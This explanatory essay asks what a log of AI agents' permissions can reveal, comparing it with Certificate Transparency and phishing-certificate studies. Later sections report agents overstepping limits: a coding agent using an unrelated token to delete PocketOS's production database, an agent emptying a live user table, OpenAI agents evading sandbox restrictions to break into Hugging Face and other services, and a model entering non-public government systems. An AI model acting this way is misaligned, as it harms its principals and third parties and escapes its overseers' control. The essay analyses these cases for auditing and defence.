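# What a log of AI agents' permissions cannot show: misuse within granted scope

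## What does a log of permissions record, and what does it leave out?

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in a loop. A language model picks an action, the program carries it out in an outside system such as a mailbox or a bank account, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next action. The agent needs permission to act in someone else's systems. The principal is the person or organisation that gives the agent this permission and on whose behalf it acts. A grant is the recorded act of giving permission for certain things and a certain time. The scope of a grant is the set of actions that the system checking the grant allows under it.

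A firm that runs many agents can keep a grant log, which records each permission granted to an agent and any later change or revocation. The log shows what each agent had permission to do but not what it did, because it doesn't record how permissions are used. Certificate Transparency, the public record of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, has the same limit.

The limit matters because an agent can do harm with a valid permission, whether by mistake, on purpose, or because someone has manipulated it. The value of a grant log depends largely on how common this misuse within scope is and how much of it tighter permissions would stop.

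### How an agent gets permission

Most of the machinery for granting permissions predates AI agents. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) set out the standard way for a person to let one program use another on her behalf. Before OAuth, someone who wanted a printing service to fetch her pictures from a photo site had to hand over her password. This gave the service access to everything in her account, and she could revoke that access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other service using it. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string that stands for a particular scope and lifetime.

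*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same mechanisms to agents. Engineers at six companies, including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division and Okta, wrote this draft. A working group of the IETF, the body that publishes the internet's technical standards, has since adopted the draft and replaced it with a successor.

Take an invented firm that wants an agent to handle its suppliers' bills. It gives the agent a 90-day grant to read the invoice mailbox and to pay any supplier up to €5,000 per payment. The steps are roughly these:

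1. The agent asks for access. The firm's head of accounts signs in to the authorization server, the service that issues grants and the tokens that carry them, and approves the request.
2. The authorization server sends the agent a code. The agent proves its own identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token.
3. The agent attaches the token to each request it sends to the mail system or the bank.
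4. The bank checks the token at every call. If the token is genuine and in date, and its scope covers the request, the bank makes the payment.

The token format that Kasselman and colleagues describe has separate fields for the agent, the user it acts for, the service that should accept the token, and the scope. Tokens often expire quickly, but the grant lasts longer, and the agent can get new tokens from the authorization server without asking the head of accounts again. In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) accordingly define a delegation as a durable authorization whose scope persists independently of any single run of the agent.

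A label such as "payments" is not enough to express a ceiling of €5,000. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, adds a field to OAuth messages for this kind of detail. Its example of a bank transfer names the amount, the currency and the creditor, and the authorization server and the bank enforce those terms together. The invoice agent's grant sets a ceiling but names no creditor.

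The bank enforces a broader scope than the firm intends. Kasselman and colleagues call the agent's task its mission, usually a sentence or two of ordinary language, and their draft doesn't cover how to translate a mission into permissions. The intended scope here is to pay what the firm owes, once, to the company it owes. The enforced scope is to pay any supplier, up to €5,000, any number of times. The bank can check whether an amount is within the limit, but it can't check whether the firm owes the money.

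### One grant and two payments

*Provable Compliance* (2026), a proposed protocol for evidence about transactions, says a record of an agent's authority should state who granted it, to which agent, for what purpose, with which counterparties and value limits, for how long, and on what conditions it ends. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a log with one entry per action, giving the agent, the human mandate behind it, the action, its target and the outcome. The table shows the invoice agent's grant in a simplified version of the first format and two of its payments in a somewhat fuller version of the second.

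| Field | Grant-log entry | Action record, first payment | Action record, second payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | G-118 | P-0455 | P-0741 |
| Time | 1 July 2026, 09:00 | 14 July 2026, 10:12 | 23 July 2026, 10:40 |
| Principal | the firm, through its head of accounts | the firm | the firm |
| Agent | invoice agent | invoice agent | invoice agent |
| Grant used | (none) | G-118 | G-118 |
| Purpose or action | read the invoice mailbox; pay suppliers | payment | payment |
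| Payee | any supplier | Harlan Paper | Harlan Paper |
| Amount | up to €5,000 per payment | €4,180 | €4,180 |
| Invoice | (none) | 2071 | 2071 |
| Number of payments | no limit | (none) | (none) |
| End of validity | 28 September 2026 | (none) | (none) |
| Status or outcome | in force | paid | paid |

The firm owed the first payment, but the second pays the same bill again. The second also passes the bank's check, because Harlan Paper is a supplier, €4,180 is under the ceiling and the token has not expired. A clerk with both action records would see within seconds that the bill was paid twice. The left-hand column alone does not show that either payment took place.

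But whether she spots it depends on how much the action records contain. Kasselman and colleagues require seven fields in an audit record, including the agent, the user, the resource, the time and the action requested. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that these fields omit details that determine an action's effect, such as its recipient. A log with only the required fields would show two payments by the same agent, but not that they were for the same bill.

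Over the 90 days the agent makes 3,000 payments, about 33 a day. The grant entry contains neither that number nor the total, which could be up to €15 million. The grant doesn't limit the total either, because the bank checks each payment separately. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on agent permissions and names aggregate limits as one of the two main remaining gaps.

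### Two histories, one entry

A history is everything the agent does over the 90 days, in order, with every payee and amount. Let *H*(*G*) be the set of histories that grant *G* permits, and let *L*(*h*) be the contents of the grant log after history *h*. The authorization server writes to the log only when it issues, changes or revokes a grant, so *L*(*h*) depends only on those events.

In one history from *H*(*G*), *h*₁, the agent makes 3,000 payments, each for a bill that the firm owes. In another, *h*₂, it also makes 3,000 payments, but 200 of them are for bills already paid. Nobody changes the grant in either history, so the log holds the same single entry after both, and *L*(*h*₁) = *L*(*h*₂). Any test *T* that takes only the log as its input must therefore give the same answer for both: *T*(*L*(*h*₁)) = *T*(*L*(*h*₂)). "No harm" would be wrong about *h*₂ and "harm" would be wrong about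 *h*₁, so the only correct answer for both is that the log does not contain enough information to tell.

Zhao proves the general version as a lemma about audits. If two possible worlds leave the same records, and a claim is true in one and false in the other, a rule that never errs must return "undecidable". Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, reaches a similar conclusion about legal evidence, that a record can settle a yes-or-no question about particular events only if its contents determine the answer. Better security for the log doesn't help, because a tamper-evident entry for G-118 proves only that nobody altered the entry, and proves nothing about the payments.

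The argument assumes that *H*(*G*) contains both a harmless and a harmful history. Suppose the firm issued a separate grant for each bill, such as permission to pay Harlan Paper €4,180 for invoice 2071 once. The agent could then pay that bill or leave it unpaid, but it could not pay it twice. A reader could learn something about the agent's conduct from the log, or at least put a tight bound on it. But the log would need 3,000 entries, making it about as long as the action log it was supposed to replace.

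It also assumes that the grant events are the same in both histories. If the head of accounts discovers the double payments in August and revokes the grant, the log after *h*₂ will contain a revocation. But she must have learned of the payments from a source other than the log, most likely a bank statement. Firms also revoke grants for other reasons, such as a change of software, so a revocation is at most a reason to ask whether there was misuse.

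Real authorization servers tend to log more than grants. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, a vendor's guide to its own product, lists the user's first consent and each token retrieval, refresh and change of scope. It suggests that repeated refreshes at odd hours can point to a runaway loop or a compromised workflow. These entries give slight evidence of use, since they show when the agent was active. An agent working around the clock with one-hour tokens would generate 2,160 refreshes in 90 days, but none would identify a payee, and *h*₁ and *h*₂ could produce exactly the same ones.

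### Actions outside the scope

The grant log also doesn't show when an agent exceeds its permission. If a fault in the bank's software lets through a payment of €7,000, the log stays the same because no one has issued, changed or revoked a permission. Microsoft recommends in its security guidance for agents that every downstream service check roles and scope again on each call, because any service that relies on an earlier check becomes the weak point. Some agents also bypass the authorization server and use a static API key, in effect a fixed password for programs, which Kasselman and colleagues call an antipattern. An agent with such a key can act for months without creating an entry in the grant log.

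The log supplies a standard against which someone can check a separate record of actions. In a case Zhao constructs, a firm's policy requires every external email with an attachment to fall within a grant that names the recipient and the file. The firm's agent emails a document to a press address after a user clicks "confirm" in a chat window. The mail gateway logs the delivery, but the authorization server's log holds no grant that covers it. Together the two records prove a breach, which neither could prove alone. The user's click does not authorize the email, because under the rules of Kasselman and colleagues a local confirmation is not an authorization until the agent ties it to a grant from the server.

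The proof works only if the grant log is complete. Zhao includes another email for which the server's log of that hour went missing in a storage migration. No surviving record shows the required grant, but it may well have existed, so the verdict is "undecidable".

The firm could catch a €7,000 payment by the invoice agent by comparing its bank statement with the €5,000 ceiling in the agent's grant. The same comparison would not catch the second payment to Harlan Paper, because that payment was within the granted scope. To catch it, the firm would also need to know what it owed Harlan Paper.

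Action logs also depend on information about permissions. Mishra and Sharad prove that ordinary action logs do not determine which grant an action ran under. In their counterexample, one agent has two overlapping delegations and six logged actions across three office tools. The actions can be divided between the delegations by run or by tool, and the logs are identical either way. If the firm had also given its invoice agent a second grant for customer refunds of up to €10,000, a €7,000 payment might be a breach of the first grant or a proper use of the second. Nobody could tell which unless the payment record included the grant's number.

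### The case for logging grants

An alternative is to log the agents' actions. *Right to History* (2026) proposes that people should have a complete and tamper-evident record of everything that agents do on their behalf on their own hardware. For the invoice agent, this would mean 3,000 payment records, plus one for every message it opens. The firm would have to store them, protect them and find somebody to read them. The grant log has one entry, which the head of accounts can read in a minute. Having so much less to store and review is the clearest advantage of logging grants, and it grows with the number of agents.

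A grant log also exposes less than payment records do. Payment records show whom the firm buys from, how much it pays and how often, which would be useful to a competitor. A grant entry shows that an agent may read a mailbox and pay suppliers up to a ceiling. A firm could show the grant entry to an outside auditor, or perhaps even publish it, far more comfortably than its payment records. However, Kasselman and colleagues warn that tokens may carry user identifiers and transaction details, and they want services to log a token's identifier or hash instead of the token. More precise grants also reveal more, and one that names Harlan Paper and €4,180 reveals as much as the payment record does.

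Action logs are often a poor record of who authorised what. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), services often log an agent's calls so that they look identical to the user's own. A token that names both the human and the agent fixes this. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) gives the example of a log entry for an agent that shut down a server. An auditor can see what happened, but not whether a policy check failed or a human approved the shutdown by mistake. Microsoft describes investigations that stall because even plentiful logs don't give a coherent account of whose authority the agent was using.

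The last advantage of a grant log, which action records can't match, is that it shows a grant before the agent has used it. Microsoft describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad read-only role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, gives it a wider role than intended and never reviews the decision. A grant log would record both grants and their dates. It would also record grants that the security team didn't know about, if they came from an authorization server that feeds the log. In Zhao's constructed case, the agent's tools let it email any domain although its task involves one outside lawyer, and a reviewer could notice this from the tool list on the first day.

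Detecting excess privilege automatically is harder. Zhao reran part of CatchBench, a benchmark by the same research group, in which the task is to flag agent configurations that grant more privilege than the agent's task needs. The rerun used 1,187 configurations from six sources. A combination of five rules scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. Flagging every configuration scored 0.601, and did slightly better than the rules on two of the six sources. The result suggests that a list of permissions is of limited use to a reader who doesn't know what each agent is for. However, the rules are rough and this is only one benchmark, so the result doesn't prove that better tools would fail.

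## What does Certificate Transparency show, and why not how a certificate is used?

A browser that opens a secure connection needs evidence that the server belongs to the website the user asked for. The website supplies a certificate, a signed file that ties a domain name to a public key. The site's operator holds the matching private key, and only someone with that key can use the certificate to pass as the site. The signature comes from a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that browser makers trust to check who controls a domain.

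The simplest check is domain validation. The applicant shows that she controls the domain, for example by placing a file the CA specifies on the site, and receives a certificate soon afterwards. Aas, who ran the non-profit behind the free CA Let's Encrypt, explains in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* (2015) that a domain-validated certificate certifies that a public key belongs to a domain. It contains nothing about the site's content, its safety or the people who run it.

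Any trusted certificate authority (CA) can issue a certificate for any domain, so one weak CA endangers every site. In 2011 attackers broke into a Dutch CA and obtained certificates that someone then used to intercept connections to Google in Iran (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2021, *Security Analysis on Practices of Certificate Authorities in the HTTPS Phishing Ecosystem*). Google had no complete list of the certificates that CAs had issued for its domains. It later proposed Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public logs that lets every domain owner see the certificates issued for its domains. Google's Chrome browser has required CT for all new certificates since April 2018 (Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues, 2018, *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*).

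### How a certificate gets into a log

Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) describes the process as it works in practice:

1. The site's operator asks a CA for a certificate and proves control of the domain.
2. The CA prepares a pre-certificate, which has all the information of the final one, and sends it to several logs.
3. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, a promise to publish the entry soon. Chrome allows the log 24 hours at most.
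4. The CA puts the timestamps into the certificate and gives it to the operator.
5. The browser looks for the timestamps when it connects to the site. Chrome wants them from two logs, or from three if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days.
6. Monitors, which are programs run by domain owners or by firms they hire, download the new entries and look for certificates that the owner never requested.

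The timestamp lets a CA issue a certificate without waiting for the log to publish it. If a log published once a day and the CA waited for publication, a new site would wait 12 hours on average for its certificate. But the timestamp is only a promise to publish, so it doesn't prove to the browser that the certificate has been published. A dishonest CA and two dishonest logs could produce a certificate that Chrome accepts and no monitor ever sees. Chrome checks a small proportion of connections against the log entries Google knows of, which can expose the fraud, but only after the browser has accepted the certificate.

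### How a Merkle tree exposes tampering

A log should not be able to change or drop a published entry without anyone noticing. CT logs achieve this with a Merkle tree, which uses a hash function *H*. *H* turns data of any length into a short string, and in practice nobody can find two inputs that give the same string.

A log with four certificates, *c*₁ to *c*₄, computes a hash for each, *h*₁ = *H*(*c*₁) and so on. It then hashes these in pairs, *h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂) and *h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄), and hashes the two results into a single root, *R*₄ = *H*(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄), which it signs and publishes. Changing one letter of *c*₂ would change *h*₂, then *h*₁₂, then the root, so anyone who had kept *R*₄ would notice.

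The tree also allows short proofs. To prove that *c*₃ is in the log, the operator sends only *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The checker hashes *c*₃, combines the result with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, combines that with *h*₁₂, and compares the outcome with the root. The number of hashes in such an inclusion proof grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, so a proof for a log of a billion certificates needs only about 30 hashes.

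When two more certificates arrive, the log hashes them into *h*₅₆ and publishes a new root, *R*₆ = *H*(*R*₄, *h*₅₆). Someone who kept *R*₄ can ask for *h*₅₆ and repeat this calculation. If the log had altered or removed any of the first four certificates, the result would not match *R*₆. This check, called a consistency proof, shows that the log has only added entries.

A dishonest log operator could still build two trees and show one to the public and the other to a chosen victim. Each tree would pass its own checks, so readers can detect the fraud only by comparing the roots they received. Monitors can do this among themselves, but browsers don't, and the IETF abandoned a scheme for comparing roots.

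The log's Merkle tree protects whatever the CA submitted, even if it is false. If a CA issues a certificate to a thief, the certificate stays in the log like any other, and somebody still has to recognise that it was issued to the wrong person.

### The errors that CT was made to catch

*Attack and Threat Model for Certificate Transparency* (Kent, 2018), an expired IETF draft, describes CT's purpose as detecting and deterring mis-issuance and making it easier to remedy. Kent calls a certificate "bogus" if the CA gave it to someone with no right to represent the domain it names (semantic mis-issuance), and "erroneous" if it breaks the format rules for its type (syntactic mis-issuance).

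Format errors are often visible in the certificate itself, and so are some weak key settings. Kim and colleagues bought certificates from several CAs and found that RapidSSL, GeoTrust and GlobalSign accepted keys with a public exponent of 3. The recommended minimum is 65,537, and an exponent of 3 can make the encryption vulnerable. Anyone can read the exponent in the certificate, so a program could search the logs for this weakness without knowing anything about the sites.

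A bogus certificate may have no visible fault, so a monitor needs information from the domain's owner about which certificates are genuine. Kent states that CT will not detect a bogus certificate unless the owner monitors the logs. The log also can't undo the damage. The owner has to ask the CA to revoke the certificate, and browsers have to act on the revocation.

An interception in 2023 shows how CT could have helped with the problem it was meant for. *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident* analyses the attack on jabber.ru, a large Russian chat service. The attackers intercepted traffic to its servers at two hosting companies. Because they controlled everything that went in and out, they passed a CA's domain check and obtained domain-validated certificates that the operator had never requested. These certificates were bogus in Kent's sense, and they were in the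 public logs, where the operator could have found them by monitoring.

The attackers could have used a certificate that did not appear in the logs. Some CAs sell unlogged certificates on request. Browsers reject certificates without a log's timestamp, but most other programs, probably including most chat clients, accept them. The logs are complete only to the extent that the programs relying on certificates reject unlogged ones.

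Even a complete log would not show that a private key had been stolen. According to the same analysis, a state could order a hosting company to copy the memory of a rented virtual server, and the server's operator could not detect this. An attacker who obtained a private key from that memory could pose as the site using its genuine certificate. Because no CA issues a new certificate, no log gains an entry. A log of agents' permissions likewise gains no entry when someone steals an agent's token.

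### Phishing sites with valid certificates

A phishing site imitates a bank or a shop to collect its customers' passwords. Scheitle and colleagues give a typical address, paypal.com-account-security.money, which belongs to whoever registered com-account-security.money, not to PayPal. The phisher controls that domain and is entitled to a certificate for it. The certificate is correctly issued, so CT has no fault to detect. But the certificate also makes the browser show signs of a secure connection, such as a padlock, which many users take to mean that the site is honest.

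Before Let's Encrypt opened, people often asked how it would keep certificates away from phishers. Aas answered that CAs "do not have sufficient ongoing visibility into sites' content". A site can change much faster than a CA can issue and revoke certificates, and a single page can be malicious while the rest of the site is harmless. An attacker refused by one CA can also go to a laxer one. Google and Microsoft crawl the web constantly, and their browsers can warn a user about a particular page. Aas also worried that if every site needs a certificate, a CA that wrongly refuses one takes the site offline, and CAs become gatekeepers of online speech.

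At first, as a compromise, Let's Encrypt checked each domain against Google's Safe Browsing list of dangerous sites and refused a certificate to any on the list. It ended these checks on 10 January 2019.

By then critics had used CT to measure the problem. The SSL Store's *PayPal Phishing Certificates Far More Prevalent Than Previously Thought* (2017) counted 15,270 certificates that Let's Encrypt had issued between March 2016 and 6 March 2017 for domain names containing "PayPal". The firm reviewed a random sample of 1,000 by hand and judged 96.7% to be for phishing, which would be about 14,766 of the total. All other CAs together had issued 461 that might have been for phishing, though not all of those CAs logged their certificates at the time.

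The SSL Store sells certificates, so it had a commercial reason to criticise a free competitor. The reviewers also judged most of the sample by the domain name alone, although they visited sites when necessary and counted doubtful cases as legitimate. Many of the sites were no longer active. The 96.7% is therefore mostly an estimate of the share of names that looked chosen for phishing, though with names like these it's probably close to the share that were used for it.

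None of this broke the rules for issuing certificates. Ross (2017), in *Over 14K 'Let's Encrypt' SSL Certificates Issued To PayPal Phishing Sites*, started a discussion of the figures on a Mozilla mailing list. Vincent Lynch, who had compiled the figures, replied that the industry's Baseline Requirements neither forbade certificates for phishing sites nor obliged CAs to revoke them.

Kim and colleagues read a later version of the same requirements more strictly and tested what CAs did in practice. They obtained two certificates from each of seven CAs and three resellers and put them on 20 phishing sites of their own. The sites copied the login page of a financial service, but they had random addresses and stored no data, to avoid harming anyone. For each supplier, the researchers reported one site to the CA and the other only to Google Safe Browsing.

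For the sites they reported directly, the results were as follows:

| Supplier of the certificate | Time until revocation |
|---|---|
| RapidSSL, GeoTrust and two resellers of their certificates | about 1 day |
| GlobalSign | about 17 days |
| Comodo, one reseller of its certificates, and cPanel | not revoked after 11 months |
| Let's Encrypt | not revoked; it replied that its policy did not allow this |
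| Go Daddy | not revoked after 11 months |

Only GlobalSign also revoked the certificate of a site that the researchers had reported to Google alone. The researchers also registered pyp-al.com, a domain that real phishers had used and Google had already blocklisted, and all ten suppliers issued a certificate for it without extra questions. Ten suppliers and 20 certificates are a small sample, but the tested CAs and closely related ones dominated the market.

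The team then took 8.8 million real phishing addresses that the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, had collected between January 2015 and June 2020, and searched 2.1 billion certificates from CT logs for the same domain names. After they removed cases in which the phisher had probably not dealt with a CA, 3.4 million certificates remained. About 252,000 of these had not yet expired, and CAs had revoked 2,895 of those (1.15%). Revocation would have had to be quick to matter, since the typical phishing site lasted under three days and its certificate was valid for at least 90 days.

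The certificates in this study came from the logs, but the logs alone could not have shown that the sites were malicious. That information came from the Working Group's reports.

Phishers sometimes break into an honest website and add a fake login page. Kim and colleagues tried to exclude these sites, which are the closest parallel to the firm's invoice agent. Suppose a shoe shop gets a certificate in January and an intruder adds a fake bank page in March. The certificate and its log entry stay the same. The domain name isn't a warning sign either, because an honest shopkeeper chose it.

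Phishers were still obtaining valid certificates in 2025. Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains*, studied 762 Danish (.dk) domains that appeared on a list of phishing sites in November 2025. They found certificates for 270 (35.4%). The real share is probably higher, because the database they searched was incomplete and lacked certificates even for 12% of popular Danish sites. Google Trust Services and Let's Encrypt, which both offer free certificates, had issued 87.4% of the certificates found for the phishing domains. The study covers only one small country's domains, so its figures can't be used to estimate a worldwide rate.

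### What a domain name gives away

The "PayPal" count suggests that someone could infer bad use from the logs, at least for some names. In an earlier open letter, *A Call To Let's Encrypt*, The SSL Store reported that only four of the 988 certificates it had examined with "PayPal" in the name appeared harmless. It asked Let's Encrypt to refuse that one word but didn't ask for a longer list, because "Apple" has many innocent uses and search-optimization firms put "Google" in their names.

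Scheitle and colleagues ran a broader search as a pilot study in 2018. They matched the names in CT logs against patterns for five well-known services, removed the services' own domains and looked through the results by eye. They found over 126,000 potential phishing domains, including 63,000 that imitated Apple and 58,000 that imitated PayPal. Other names imitated the tax authorities of Australia, Britain and the United States. The researchers didn't check what was on the sites, so the 126,000 domains are suspicious by name but not confirmed as phishing.

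Most phishing domains don't imitate a brand's name. Kim and colleagues searched their 527,793 known phishing domains for imitations of 1,345 brands and found 75,440, or 14.3%. The true share must be somewhat higher, since they left out brands whose names occur inside ordinary English words. A monitor that flagged every imitation they found would have missed about six in seven of the phishing domains.

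Other certificate details do little to distinguish phishing sites from harmless ones. Pelekoudas and colleagues compared phishing domains with popular sites and with little-visited ones that were probably harmless. About 94% of the phishing certificates were valid for roughly three months, but so were about 95% of those on little-visited sites. Around 20% of phishing domains had one hyphen in the name, against 5% of popular ones, but the little-visited sites again overlapped with the phishing sites. No single feature reliably separated the groups, though the researchers think several together might help.

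A combination that worked might soon stop working. In the discussion that Ross started, Florian Weimer objected that people would find ways around any general rule for spotting phishing names, and that recognising malicious content requires looking at it.

The name on a certificate can suggest phishing, because a phisher often needs a deceptive name and has to put it on the certificate. The invoice agent's grant, G-118, contains no such clue. The firm wrote it for an honest purpose before anything went wrong, and its wording is the same whether the agent pays Harlan Paper once or twice. A reader can see that the grant is broad, which is a reason to worry about misuse but not evidence that it happened.

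### Where certificates and grants part ways

The analogy holds for the job CT was designed to do. Suppose someone tricks the firm's authorization server into issuing a grant, G-119, that lets an unknown agent pay suppliers. The log entry might look flawless to an outsider, but the head of accounts would recognise it as false because she knows which grants she approved, much as the operator of jabber.ru knew which certificates he had requested.

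But CT has an enforcement mechanism that an ordinary grant log lacks. CAs log their certificates because browsers reject those without timestamps from a log. The invoice agent's bank checks the token and pays whether or not anyone logged the grant. To enforce logging the same way, banks and mail services would have to refuse tokens without proof of logging. Otherwise an attacker could use an unlogged grant, as the attackers of jabber.ru could have used an unlogged certificate.

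Anyone can read a public log, including attackers. Scheitle and colleagues created 11 subdomains with random names and revealed them only through CT. The first lookups came between 73 seconds and about three minutes after each entry appeared in a log. One machine then probed 30 ports on the researchers' servers, and its operator probably had bad intentions. Attackers could likewise use a public log of grants to find out which agents can move money, so a firm might prefer to show it only to auditors.

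The largest difference is who can check for misuse. CT doesn't have to detect phishing because websites are public and others can check them. Google can visit a suspicious page and users can report it, without the phisher's cooperation. These checks come late for the first victims. Outsiders could also check what agents do in public, such as posting on a forum, but payments and emails are mostly private. Apart from the firm itself, only the bank and Harlan Paper could see that the agent paid €4,180 a second time, and neither has Google's reasons to look for misuse.

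A certificate also gives its holder much less power than a grant does. It binds a key to a name, so a phisher who has one must still persuade somebody to type in a password. Grant G-118 lets an agent read every message in a mailbox and send money to any supplier, and the second payment went through without anyone being deceived.

This breadth makes a grant more dangerous than a certificate, but a grant can also be limited in more ways. A CA can't issue a certificate that works only for honest pages, because browsers can't enforce that condition, and nothing in a CT log limits what a website can do to its visitors. A bank can enforce limits on the payee, the amount or the number of payments, such as the €5,000 ceiling on each payment in G-118.

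## How can one tell whether a harm fell inside the scope, and how often does it?

The bank's €5,000 ceiling divides the invoice agent's possible payments into those the bank will make and those it will refuse. Knowing that a payment did harm doesn't tell anyone which side of that line it was on, or whether the firm wanted it made. Three questions sort this out:

1. Did the enforced scope allow the action?
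2. Did the principal mean to allow it?
3. Would the grant log read the same if the harm had not happened?

One can tell whether the enforced scope allowed an action by looking at the grant and how the checking system applies it. The grant must come from someone who controls the resource and go to the agent or its principal. An agent that logs in with a stranger's password it found online has passed a check but has no grant.

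It is harder to establish what the principal meant to allow. The best evidence dates from before the action, such as the task description, standing instructions or a contract. The principal's later statements are weaker evidence, since few people say they intended a loss. The comparison of grant logs also stops at the harm, so a revocation made in response doesn't count as a difference.

The bank's rules allowed the second payment to Harlan Paper, the firm didn't want to pay the bill twice, and the log holds the single entry G-118 with or without that payment. The log would differ if the agent had changed its permissions before causing the harm. For example, the authorization server might let the invoice agent amend its own grant, and the agent might raise its ceiling to €50,000 before paying a forged bill. The log would then show the new ceiling and its date, and a reviewer could ask who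 had approved it.

### Why the enforced scope can be wider than the intended scope

The bank can't check whether the firm owes money, so some gap between the two scopes is unavoidable. Other gaps come from misunderstandings about what a setting does. In September 2026 Meta's agent Muse accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that the tech reviewer Matt Robb was selling, and gave the buyer his pickup address. According to Mint, an Indian business newspaper, Robb had set a permission to "Always" but thought Muse would still ask him about offers. Meta replied that Muse had not breached its privacy controls, and promised a clearer prompt. Robb and Meta can both be right, because the setting allowed a sale that Robb didn't mean to authorize.

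A permission can also apply to the wrong target. The AI Incident Database's page *AI agent system users* describes a July 2026 report by the software engineer Bruno Lemos, who asked OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to generate data for local testing. The agent ran the project's tests and then a cleanup command that emptied the table of users. The project had listed the live database's address as the address of its test database. Lemos presumably had no objection to the agent emptying a test database, and the live database accepted the same command.

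### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. In April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is the founder's account of what followed.

The agent found a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains from the command line. The agent used it to send Railway one delete request. Nine seconds later the production database was gone, along with the backups in the same volume. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their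 bookings.

The enforced scope allowed the deletion. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token had account-wide access, the broadest level available. Railway's API handled the request like one from any script.

Crane did not mean to allow the deletion. The task concerned staging, and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a standing rule against running irreversible commands in git, a version-control program, unless the user requested them. The rule doesn't literally cover storage volumes, but reading it as permission to delete a database would be strange. The explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards in reply to a question.

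A log of Railway tokens would have been the same without the deletion, because the agent used a token that already existed.

The same log could have shown the danger beforehand if it had listed each token's purpose beside its enforced scope. An entry with "manage custom domains" in one column and "everything in the account, including deletion of volumes" in the other would stand out even to a reader unfamiliar with Cursor. An entry with only the purpose would have been falsely reassuring. Crane writes that Railway did not warn him of the token's scope when he created it, so his own notes would probably have listed only the purpose.

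Nobody gave the token to the agent, which complicates the case. Crane made it for a command-line tool, and Railway checks the token without checking who holds it. A log limited to agents' permissions would have omitted the token. To be useful here, a log must cover every credential the agent can reach.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether he could have had a narrower token. Crane says that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a single workspace or project, some of them limited to one environment, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. These tokens are limited in where they work but not in what they can do there, except through a separate OAuth route for outside apps. Crane therefore seems right about operations but wrong about environments.

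Sources also disagree about the date, but the deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. The AI Incident Database's copy of *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), a news report, gives the date as "Friday, April 25". However, 25 April was a Saturday, and the same report places an announcement of 23 April one day before the incident. Crane also calls 23 April the day before, and mentions a Friday afternoon. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) dates Crane's post to 25 April, and Crane writes in that post that the agent deleted the database "yesterday afternoon".

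PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab says Railway recovered all of it and now delays API deletions by 48 hours so that customers can undo them. The recovery doesn't change any of the three answers. The rental firms still lost a weekend to emergency work.

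### Break-ins without a grant

Two OpenAI incidents from 2026 also involved agents doing things that nobody had asked for, but these agents acted outside any grant.

In July about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were supposed to be solving tasks in a cybersecurity test. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that they searched for ways around the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet, and eventually ran code on Hugging Face's production systems. According to an opinion piece on a US congressman's website, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), the agents also used exposed logins to enter at least four other services.

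Those services accepted the logins, much as Railway accepted Crane's token, but the cases differ in whose credentials were used. Crane's token belonged to the agent's own principal and opened that principal's account. OpenAI had no permission from Hugging Face to run code there, so the agents had no scope to stay within.

The other incident came to light in September. An OpenAI model had trouble finding public statistics it was researching and entered non-public parts of an Australian government service. OpenAI said that the model had acted without permission, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Mint discusses this incident and Robb's keyboard as examples of what can happen when an agent has a wide permission, but only the keyboard fits that description, because OpenAI had no permission for the non-public parts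 of the service.

The table applies the three questions to the cases so far.

| Case | Did the enforced scope allow it? | Did the principal mean to allow it? | Would the grant log read the same without the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second payment to Harlan Paper (invented) | yes | no | yes |
| Invoice agent raises its own ceiling and pays a forged bill (invented) | yes | no | no |
| Keyboard sale by Muse | yes | no | yes |
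| Lemos's live database | yes | no | yes |
| PocketOS | yes, through a token made for another purpose | no | yes |
| Hugging Face | no | no | yes |
| Australian government service | no | no | yes |

The last column has a "yes" for the break-ins too, because breaking into a system doesn't create a grant.

### How American law draws the line

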